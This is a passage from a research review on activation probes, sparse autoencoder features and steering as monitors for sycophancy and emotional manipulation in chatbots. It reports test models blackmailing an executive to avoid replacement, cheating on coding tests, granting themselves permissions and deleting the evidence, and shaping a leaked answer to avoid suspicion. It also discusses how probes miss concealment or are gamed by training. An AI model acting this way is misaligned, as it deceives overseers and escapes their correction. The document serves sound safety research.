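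The blackmail experiments are closer to emotional exploitation, since blackmail works through fear. In a test scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. But a stronger reading doesn't always mean more of the same behaviour. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, while with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

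In coding tests that the model could only pass by cheating, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, in some cases while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is some of the best evidence that activations can contain a cause of bad behaviour that the text doesn't show. Because the researchers added the vector themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without intervention, or whether a probe would detect it.

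Sofroniew and colleagues suggest tracking emotion vectors during deployment, so that a spike in desperation or panic would trigger extra scrutiny of the reply. It's hard to say which vector an operator should track to detect emotional manipulation. Sycophancy is associated with the positive emotion vectors and blackmail with the desperation vector, but a chatbot that says "I want to say one more thing" may not activate any of these much.

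### Searching training transcripts for suspicious features

The largest published use of SAE features for monitoring is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff used an automated pipeline to build pairs of contrasting texts and find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

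If new transcripts resemble the reference set, a cutoff like this makes each feature flag about 1% of them, even if none contain bad behaviour. With 50 features that fire independently, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag. Anthropic therefore used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

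A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged one transcript in which the model searched the computer's files for information on how its work would be graded, and found it. Features with similar labels were also active in two cover-ups from internal coding sessions. In one, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then deleted the evidence. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it with an error range chosen to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

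The second cover-up shows that feature readings can add evidence about intent. No worrying features were active when the model ran the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it really did find the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. But the text alone would have revealed both cover-ups, since the model called one plan "sneaky" and, in the other case, wrote out its reasoning about how not to look suspicious.

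A less dramatic episode is a better argument for reading activations. A safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active while it did this, although the text didn't mention hiding anything. But another tool, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

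The "manipulation" in these episodes consisted of searching for files and hiding evidence, and the model never played on anyone's feelings. The feature's name is therefore no reason to expect it to activate when a companion app guilt-trips a user. Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies, and they don't show how many bad transcripts the features missed.

### A strong reading can come before a refusal

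The Mythos Preview experiments suggest that a more active "manipulation" feature does not necessarily mean the model is more likely to manipulate. In one session, an early version of the model had searched for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common.

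Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the idea of a harmful action and a negative judgement of it. The idea may be more influential at a low level, and the judgement at a high level.

Requests to manipulate people could cause a similar problem. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help increase engagement among young, lower-income users with "high-spending behavior", the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, as it recognised that the request was harmful. A monitor that treated this activity as a warning about the model would flag Claude even though it was objecting to exploitation.

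### What Anthropic measured in deployment

For conversations outside training, Anthropic mostly relied on text. Language models read transcripts and rated the emotion that Mythos Preview expressed. They rated it as negative in 1–2% of cases, nearly all of them when Mythos Preview was failing at a task. These monitors missed a problem that several employees reported, in which Mythos Preview gave up on a task and refused to continue. This work didn't measure whether the model manipulated anyone or test emotion probes on live conversations.

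Anthropic compared probes with a text judge on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Correlations between the probe and judge scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across different kinds of emotion. Many of the disagreements came from replies in which the model described an emotion without expressing it, so they are not necessarily signs of hidden feelings. In one reply, the model wrote "Not distress exactly" and then described a kind of resistance. The judge scored this as low in emotion, while the probe gave a high reading for concepts related to depression.

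SAE features had the same weakness. Features for fake smiles and hidden struggle were active when the model wrote that it didn't want to perform emotions it didn't feel. Anthropic thinks the features may have reflected only the literal subject of the text.

Anthropic continued to monitor activations in later models, checking Claude Mythos 5 for signs of misbehaviour and negative reactions that the model didn't put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a different method, in which a network called a natural language autoencoder produces written descriptions of the activations. A Claude-based investigator receives these descriptions instead of a list of active features.

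One pattern it found was a model considering a caveat important but leaving it out of its reply. This closely resembles the withheld criticism that makes emotional sycophancy so hard to detect, so a reliable detector for it would be valuable. The investigator mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on ordinary conversations. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had also warned that a similar tool's descriptions can include invented details.

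In another example from the same card, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. But the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. If the descriptions are right, a chatbot may behave better with simulated users than with real people who depend on it.

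### Emotions or situations?

Hiranya Peiris, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the emotion vectors measure what drives behaviour. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) describes two explanations that fit Anthropic's published results. The model may have internal states that work like emotions, or it may represent its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether its actions can be undone. In the second case, vectors built from emotional stories would capture only part of that representation, because people describe such situations in emotional language.

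A desperation probe could then miss concealment when the model is calm and has plenty of options, much as a praise probe misses undue agreement.

Anthropic's results give some support to the second explanation. Adding "calm" to Sonnet 4.5 made blackmail and cheating less common, but adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" to an early version of Mythos Preview made destructive actions more common, partly because the model spent less time thinking before acting. Adding "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same protective effect as adding "paranoid", a feeling. Peiris argues that both could put the model in a situation that calls for care. Different emotions might instead have different effects on different tasks, though Peiris objects that this would make the emotional explanation hard to disprove.

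Peiris also cites a case where "satisfied" and "hopeful" readings rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This case seems less persuasive, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

The proposed test is to run the emotion probes on the two cover-ups, which Anthropic analysed with SAE features without reporting emotion readings. In the permissions case, the model's state looked excited while it built the exploit and purely strategic while it hid the evidence. If the emotion readings went flat while it hid the evidence but the concealment features stayed active, the emotion vectors would miss the important signal. A simpler check would be to compute the angles between the concealment features and the 171 emotion vectors.

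Two episodes are too few to show what drives a model's behaviour in general. But if the emotion vectors stayed flat during them, that would show that an emotion-based monitor can miss deliberate concealment. Researchers could run the same test on companion apps by comparing sparse autoencoder features with emotion vectors on "Please don't leave, I need you!" and "I want to say one more thing". The emotion vectors would probably activate on the first message, but perhaps not on the second.

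Shu and colleagues gave 9,870 short texts about emotional experiences to three smaller models, two Gemma and one Llama, and used existing SAEs to see which features were active in each layer. Features for grammar and formatting appeared first, then features for topics and events, and later features for emotions. They suggest that probes for emotion in the middle layers may be detecting events associated with the emotion instead. For example, a probe for grief might detect funerals.

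Anthropic took its vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model, so this criticism may not apply to them. Shu and colleagues also found that disgust had few features of its own, while features for surprise were often active during other emotions. They studied only six basic emotions, which don't include guilt or loneliness.

### SAE features compared with probes

Once researchers have chosen a feature, using it as a detector takes almost the same calculation as a linear probe and about as little compute. But the feature's weights were trained to help reconstruct activations from all kinds of text, not to separate labelled examples, so a probe trained on enough good labels should usually be the better detector.

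Published comparisons mostly show no consistent advantage for SAEs over simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) found that difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in Gemma models, and that SAEs weren't competitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs in conditions that might have favored them, such as few examples, unreliable labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. Neither comparison was about emotional manipulation, but someone building a manipulation monitor would also have to work with scarce, unreliable labels.

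An earlier comparison favoured SAEs. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues built probes by subtracting activations, using the same handful of examples they had used to find the SAE features. They couldn't tell what any of the probes represented from the texts that activated them, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as expected. But they didn't measure how accurately the probes detected the concepts, and a probe can be accurate even if it is hard to interpret. They caution that SAEs' advantage may apply only when there are very few examples.

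SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to label. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't. They looked at which features were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflict. When they amplified it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. They found this feature without a set of examples labelled "internal conflict".

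Someone studying companion apps could run the "one more thing" goodbye and the plain goodbye through an open model, list the features whose activations differ most, and read other passages that activate those features. If one responded to baiting people with withheld information, they could use it to find more examples in donated chats, have people label them, and train an ordinary probe for live use. The search might also find no such feature. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so failing to find one for a particular kind of manipulation wouldn't show that the model has no internal sign of it.

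## Experiments that change the model with the same signal

If a search like this found a feature for baiting people with withheld information, researchers could test whether it affects behaviour. They could add its direction to the model's activations and see whether a plain goodbye turns into "I want to say one more thing". In a live chat, an operator might remove the direction whenever a monitor flags a reply, hoping to get a better reply.

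Steering can be used to test whether a feature causes a behaviour or to intervene in a live conversation, but the two uses need different evidence. A causal test can use steering strengths that no user would ever encounter, and it succeeds if the behaviour changes more than it would after steering of the same strength in a random direction. A live intervention has to give the user a better reply and leave harmless conversations unchanged.

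### Why a good detector may steer badly

Suppose activations have two dimensions. In the first, guilt-tripping farewells average 4 higher than plain ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each kind. In the second, the averages differ by only 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5. A detector should rely mostly on the second dimension, where the gap is two standard deviations instead of one.

If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear detector divides the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives the direction (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). With bell-shaped distributions, its AUROC is about 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the plain difference in means, (4, 1). But adding (0.25, 4) to an activation hardly changes the first number, which accounts for most of the difference between the farewells. If later layers use that number to produce the plea, (0.25, 4) will be worse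 for steering than (4, 1), even though it is the better detector.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how much examples vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives almost exactly the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more for the variation. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly.

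In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But when used to steer the models towards true answers, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which one direction detected made-up names perfectly but barely changed the model's behaviour. A direction for refusal did change the model's behaviour, but was only a weak detector.

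None of these experiments involved emotional manipulation, but they suggest that an operator should keep separate vectors for detection and steering and test each on the task it is used for. Keeping two vectors adds almost no overhead.

### Less sycophancy or less agreement?

A vector that makes a model agree less might make it less sycophantic, or might make it contradict people who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checked this by giving Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics. Buchan prompted the model to talk like a friend, share its genuine opinion and say whether it agreed with the user. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs may prefer cats, but if it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably going along with the user.

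Llama agreed with both sides on seven topics, nearly all matters of taste. Buchan built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Adding it cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But the model also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. The paper reports this drop as 20% in one comparison and 14% in another. A test using only false claims would have missed this drop, because Llama already almost never agreed with those.

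With the friendly prompt, the model agreed with 93% of the statements on the seven topics, compared with 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with one asking for an expert's honest assessment. Buchan also steered the model under these prompts, at half the earlier strength. Agreement with correct facts fell from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt, but by only 3% with the friendly prompt.

Buchan suggests that the friendly context partly protects factual answers. But in another of the paper's tests, with the friendly prompt and the same steering strength, the model agreed with correct facts only 78% of the time, so the protection may be weaker than it looks. The neutral result is still a warning for general assistants, since steering in a neutral context would remove very little sycophancy and a lot of correct agreement.

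The activations did distinguish the two kinds of agreement, which mostly occupied different parts of the space. The steering vector overlapped with both about equally, so it couldn't target just one. Buchan calls this distinction readable but not "writable". A monitor could therefore work in a model where this kind of steering fails.

These results seem to conflict with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who steered sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise fairly separately, but the two studies used different methods. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled the two kinds of agreement separately before computing their directions. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, which produces a vector that contains whatever the two kinds of agreement share. Buchan also steered at an early layer, and in the early layers of Vennemeyer and colleagues' main model, the two kinds had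 nearly the same direction. The studies also tested sycophancy on different material. Vennemeyer and colleagues used false claims that the model could correct, while Buchan mostly used preferences with no right answer.

Someone building a guilt-tripping vector could apply the same lesson by including sincere, affectionate goodbyes among the harmless examples. After steering, they should check that the chatbot can still say "I'll miss you" when a user is leaving for good.

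Advice is closer to what people discuss with companions. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on situations from Reddit. A probe on the model's activations before it replied predicted whether the person needed pushback, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Yet the model pushed back in only 19% of the cases where the probe correctly flagged a need for it.

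Steering against the persona vector for sycophancy raised warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but also raised unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%. Some of these tests reused examples used to build the direction, so the gains may be smaller on new conversations. Even so, making a model less sycophantic is clearly different from making it challenge people well.

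### Steering with a Skeptic or a Judge

Kelkar and colleagues asked whether a vector has to target sycophancy. They compared ready-made vectors for three critical roles with one built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. In the test, a user stated a view on a philosophical question and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched the user's view.

On average, the roles achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. These percentages are based on the change in the log-odds of the two answers, which measure how strongly the model leaned towards the user's answer. A model can lean less towards an answer and still choose it, so the results differ when measured by the model's choices.

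| Vector | Change in sycophantic choices, Gemma (from 59.7%) | Change in sycophantic choices, Qwen (from 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at sycophancy | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −9.6 points | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 points | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −9.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Random, at the roles' strength | +3.0 points | −1.6 points |

By this measure, the roles matched the targeted vector's effect in Gemma but had only about 62% of it in Qwen, mainly because the Judge role changed so few choices.

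The Qwen results are also harder to interpret. Steering Qwen towards Devil's Advocate reduced the log-odds by the same amount as steering it away from Contrarian, although the names suggest that these should have opposite effects. On average, random vectors reduced the log-odds too, though their effects varied widely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

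Qwen still gave the correct fact on 16 true and false claims when steered with Skeptic, Judge or the targeted vector. This looks better than Buchan's result, but an AI reviewer graded the replies knowing which vector had produced each one. It also gave credit if the right fact appeared anywhere in a reply, even alongside misleading agreement. With Devil's Advocate, three of the 16 replies didn't settle the question.

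Kelkar and colleagues list other limits, including that they used a single multiple-choice benchmark, steered at only one layer and had to tune the steering strengths by hand. They didn't test general capabilities or praise, or compare the roles with the persona vector for sycophancy. The study is good evidence that several directions can reduce agreement, but it gives no reason to use a Skeptic score to detect flattery.

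### Adding and removing empathy

Cadile steered three small models with their empathy directions. In Dolphin, the version of Llama without safety training, adding the direction produced more empathic replies in 94.4% of tests. Removing it produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" over and over. Qwen and Phi-3 stayed coherent whether the direction was added or removed, but steering worked in only about two-thirds of tests.

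Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, though Phi-3's results complicate this. Another possible explanation is that Dolphin broke down because the steering was much stronger relative to its own activations. At one of the layers tested, a strength of 10 moved Dolphin's activations about ten times as far as the gap between its average activations for empathic and unempathic texts. At Qwen's best detection layer, the same strength moved activations by less than Qwen's own gap. This explanation doesn't account for why adding empathy worked so much better than removing it.

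Steering was also less effective in a scenario about suicide, succeeding in half of the tests for Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile suggests that models may resist steering in dangerous situations. But all three models already gave fairly empathic replies in this scenario, which left less room for steering to add empathy.

The study used only three scenarios, with five samples per condition, and judged coherence by simple checks such as repetition. The asymmetry it found between adding and subtracting still matters for an operator who wants to remove a harmful trait, because even if adding guilt makes a chatbot plead, subtracting it may not produce a decent goodbye.

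### Activation capping

A vector applied to every reply changes the good ones too. The activation capping method in *The Assistant Axis* tries to avoid this by changing activations only when they fall below a set point on the axis that separates the default assistant from other characters:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed position along the axis. If the minimum is 10 and the current position is 12, the second term is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the position is 4, the rule adds $6v$, which raises the position to 10. The rule doesn't change any part of the activation at right angles to the axis.

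The researchers applied the rule at every token, in eight neighbouring layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which they say is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. If so, capping must also slightly change many ordinary replies, since some of their tokens will fall below the minimum.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a reduction of that size. Performance hardly changed on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best setting using these same kinds of results, so results on a fresh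 test might be slightly worse.

The evidence from emotional conversations consists of individual replays. In one, Qwen originally called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The user's messages were the same with and without capping, so the replays don't show how a person would have responded to the capped model.

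Returning the score to normal does not show that the behaviour has recovered. *ContextEcho* steered Qwen towards the assistant end of the axis after the model had drifted during long coding sessions. Its position recovered, but a judge reading the replies saw no matching recovery. That experiment steered only one layer, while capping seems to need several. Whether it acts on one layer or several, the intervention sets the position directly, so an operator needs another measure to check whether it worked.

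*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found that adjusting the push to the model's current position helped. When system prompts told models to be dishonest or dismissive, the adjusted push worked about as well as a constant one, preserved capabilities better, and avoided the repetition that built up over several turns.

### Wanted warmth and role-play

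The capping benchmarks don't measure whether comforting replies still comfort people, or whether a role-played character such as a pirate still sounds convincing. The method doesn't rule out role-play, since capped Qwen would still play the insider-information dealer while refusing to help with unethical requests. But if storytelling and role-play overlap inside the model, as *Many Are My Names* suggests, capping could make harmless fiction blander. In a companion app, it might remove both Jessie's guilt trips and the personality that users want.

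Capping only extreme warmth might not protect users either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to make Llama 3.1 70B seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. In the longer of two trials, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks.

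People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best and also became most attached to them. Across all strengths, relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with relationship-avoiding ones. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A month of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

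If a cap turned an overbearing companion into a moderately warm one, it could make users more attached. This is a guess, because Kirk and colleagues changed relationship-seeking across whole conversations and didn't test capping. Attachment isn't the same as manipulation, but an operator would need to measure users' attachment instead of assuming that a calmer model is safer for them.

A monitor could limit the damage by deciding when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a direction that makes models more willing to say "I don't know". In Llama, steering every question made the model abandon 7% of the answers it had got right. Steering only when a probe predicted that the model had no correct answer reduced this to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit on wrong answers the model was uncertain about. In Gemma, the probe prevented very little of this loss. The model's uncertainty about the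 first token of its answer, a simpler signal, worked better than the probe in Llama but not in the other models. For a companion app, it would make more sense to steer when a monitor detects exploitation than when it detects distance from the default assistant.

### When the score becomes a training target

Instead of steering, a developer could train the model to keep its sycophancy score low, but this changes what the score means. A student project at Stanford tried it with Qwen2.5-7B, using multiple-choice science questions on which the user always stated a wrong answer. The reward was

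$$r = \text{correct} - \frac{J}{100} - \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is a language-model judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how much the reply deferred to the user. The position along the sycophancy persona vector is $p$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation before training.

The persona-vector score fell by more than one standard deviation on 200 new questions. The judge's rating fell by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. When the reward included the judge but not the persona vector, the rating fell by 4 to 7 points and the persona-vector score rose slightly.

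The reward formula probably explains much of this. Lowering the persona-vector score by one standard deviation earned as much reward as lowering the judge's rating from 100 to 0, so the model could increase its reward far more by changing its activations. Most of the fall in the persona-vector score came from writing different text, but about a quarter came from changes in how the model processed the same text. The project tried one model, one task and one weighting, and ran the combined training only once. A different weighting might have lowered both scores.

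The broader problem, which doesn't depend on this weighting, is that a low score after training may not mean the model is less sycophantic. Before training, a low score is evidence of less sycophancy because the two tend to go together. But training rewards anything that lowers the score, including changes that don't affect the behaviour. Many such changes are possible because the score measures a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

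Choosing among finished replies can cause a milder version of the same problem. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to pick, from 64 replies, the one that best matched a human adviser's approach. The improvement was only 28% as large when measured by a second model as when measured by the first. A live system that keeps rewriting a reply until its probe stops flagging it would likewise select for the probe's mistakes.

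A developer who trains or selects a model against a probe therefore needs another check that wasn't used in training or selection, such as people labelling a sample of replies. Anthropic's approach of turning common failures into practice scenarios optimizes less directly against the detector, because the detector's score isn't the reward. Training still changes the activations, so the developer would have to retest the probe on the new model.

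## Activation probes already used on live traffic

Google runs activation probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses, to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks, even though it must retest every probe when it updates the model. So probes can work at the scale of a large commercial chatbot. This doesn't show that they could catch manipulation, because Kramár and colleagues studied a kind of misuse that appears in the user's prompt and that security experts can label.

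### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of pooling a probe's token scores into one number, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's direction.

Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens matter. A small neural network first turns each activation $x_j$ into a shorter list of numbers, $y_j$. The probe then learns a vector $q$, which sets how much weight a token gets, and a vector $v$, which sets how harmful the token looks:

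$$s_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The full probe runs several of these calculations side by side and adds up the results. Rolling-window pooling does the same calculation within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$s_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

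Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 10, and each harmless token scores −1. Suppose also that attention pooling gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of a harmless one, and that the monitor flags any pooled score above 0.

| Pooling method | Score with 500 harmless tokens | Score with 900,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.5 |
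| Rolling window | 10 | 10 |

In the long prompt, the mean comes almost entirely from harmless text. Attention pooling does better, but the 900,000 small weights on harmless tokens still add up to far more than the 100 large ones. The rolling window gives the same score in both cases because it never covers more than ten tokens at once.

Researchers placed harmful requests before, after or inside huge codebases. Harmless prompts of the same kind averaged over 900,000 tokens. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.1% of these long attacks but only 13.7% of short ones. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks, and the rolling-window probe missed 3.0%. None of the three had been trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts fixed most of the problem but used 22 times the resources.

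Taking a maximum can also cause many false positives. One version had 20 vectors like $v$ and, for each, kept only the highest-scoring token instead of averaging over ten. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

A companion's reply is usually short, so even mean pooling might be good enough for Jessie's farewells. Pooling over the conversations of a whole relationship would be much harder. Allan Brooks's transcript, for example, is longer than the longest prompts in Google's test.

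### How often the Gemini probe is wrong

The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. The table compares it with the mean-pooled probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt text.

| | Rolling-window probe | Mean-pooled linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
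| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Long | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |

The rolling-window probe performs about as well as Flash overall, despite using very little compute. Its highest error rates in the table are on multi-turn conversations, which are the most relevant to manipulation. It missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and flagged about one in nine harmless conversations that resembled them. Flash missed half as many of these attacks but raised more false alarms.

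The multi-turn figures are also the least certain. The reported percentages are consistent with the probe flagging seven of just 61 harmless test conversations. With so few conversations, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might improve the probe a lot.

Even the 0.7% figure is weak evidence about emotional conversations, because the ordinary short prompts in this test were all about coding. The error rates also come from test sets, so the deployed probes may do better or worse on live traffic.

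These numbers also depend on the choice of threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembled an attack. These weights seem reasonable for cybersecurity, where wrongly flagging a student's question about a famous data breach is an annoyance. For manipulation, the harmless messages that resemble the real thing are sincere goodbyes and comfort for grieving people. If a flag interrupts the conversation, false alarms on these messages may be the worst kind, so an operator would need very different weights.

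### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Google's researchers also tested cascades that combined the probe with a language model. They searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the lowest error at each level of computing cost.

The best cascade of the probe and Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash and made fewer errors than either alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case made fewer errors than Flash. The saving is much clearer than the improvement in accuracy, which is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

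Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse. The probe and the language model make different mistakes, and it's sometimes better to trust the probe when it is very confident.

A cascade will work on manipulation only if its second stage is good at judging the cases that the first classifies unreliably. That may not be true of flattery, since the GPT-5.4 judge that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested was not very good at recognising excessive praise. Adding a language model as the second stage could therefore increase expense without improving accuracy much.

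### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Emotional manipulation is a vaguer category than cyberattacks, but probes have been built for another vague category. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes meant to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. This was a laboratory study using Llama 3.3 70B, but the researchers designed it with live monitoring in mind.

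GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it first invent varied situations and then write messages in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could identify too easily.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, five of which contained real text, including medical notes and writing about mental health. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a manipulation probe without collecting thousands of private chats.

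The probes also needed very little compute. The researchers estimated that an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or a million times as many. The estimate for the probe assumes that the chatbot has already computed the activations.

The probes had AUROC scores comparable to those of medium-sized text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They did worse at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. They recommend using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

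Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probes, and with more examples they beat the best prompted text monitor. The comparison isn't quite fair because the text monitors didn't get the same extra training. Still, the result suggests that a practical way to build a manipulation probe is to start with invented conversations and then add a few dozen labelled replies from a real app.

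The best way to pool scores differed from Google's. Methods that used every token did best, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Methods that kept only the highest score were less consistent. The right choice therefore depends on the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

The main reason for caution is how the researchers chose their test cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. An equivalent test for manipulation would leave out ambiguous replies that a live monitor would have to score, such as the Replika companion's "But until then, you always have me".

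The probes still reacted to single words. One classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". A manipulation probe might react to "lonely" or "miss" in the same way.

### Reading the reply as the model writes it

The probes in Google's paper read only the model's input. That makes sense for cyberattacks, because the request is often the evidence. But manipulation occurs in the reply, so two chatbots can receive the same message from a lonely user and only one may exploit that loneliness. Duszenko found that undue agreement can also build up while a model is writing, so a probe that stops at the end of the prompt may stop too early to detect it.

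Newer systems also monitor the model's replies. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe scores every token of the user's requests and the model's replies, and its score should fall if the model refuses a harmful request.

To train it, the researchers had a language model divide conversations into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. A language-model judge answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If uncertain answers led to different conclusions, the chunk got no label and didn't count directly in training.

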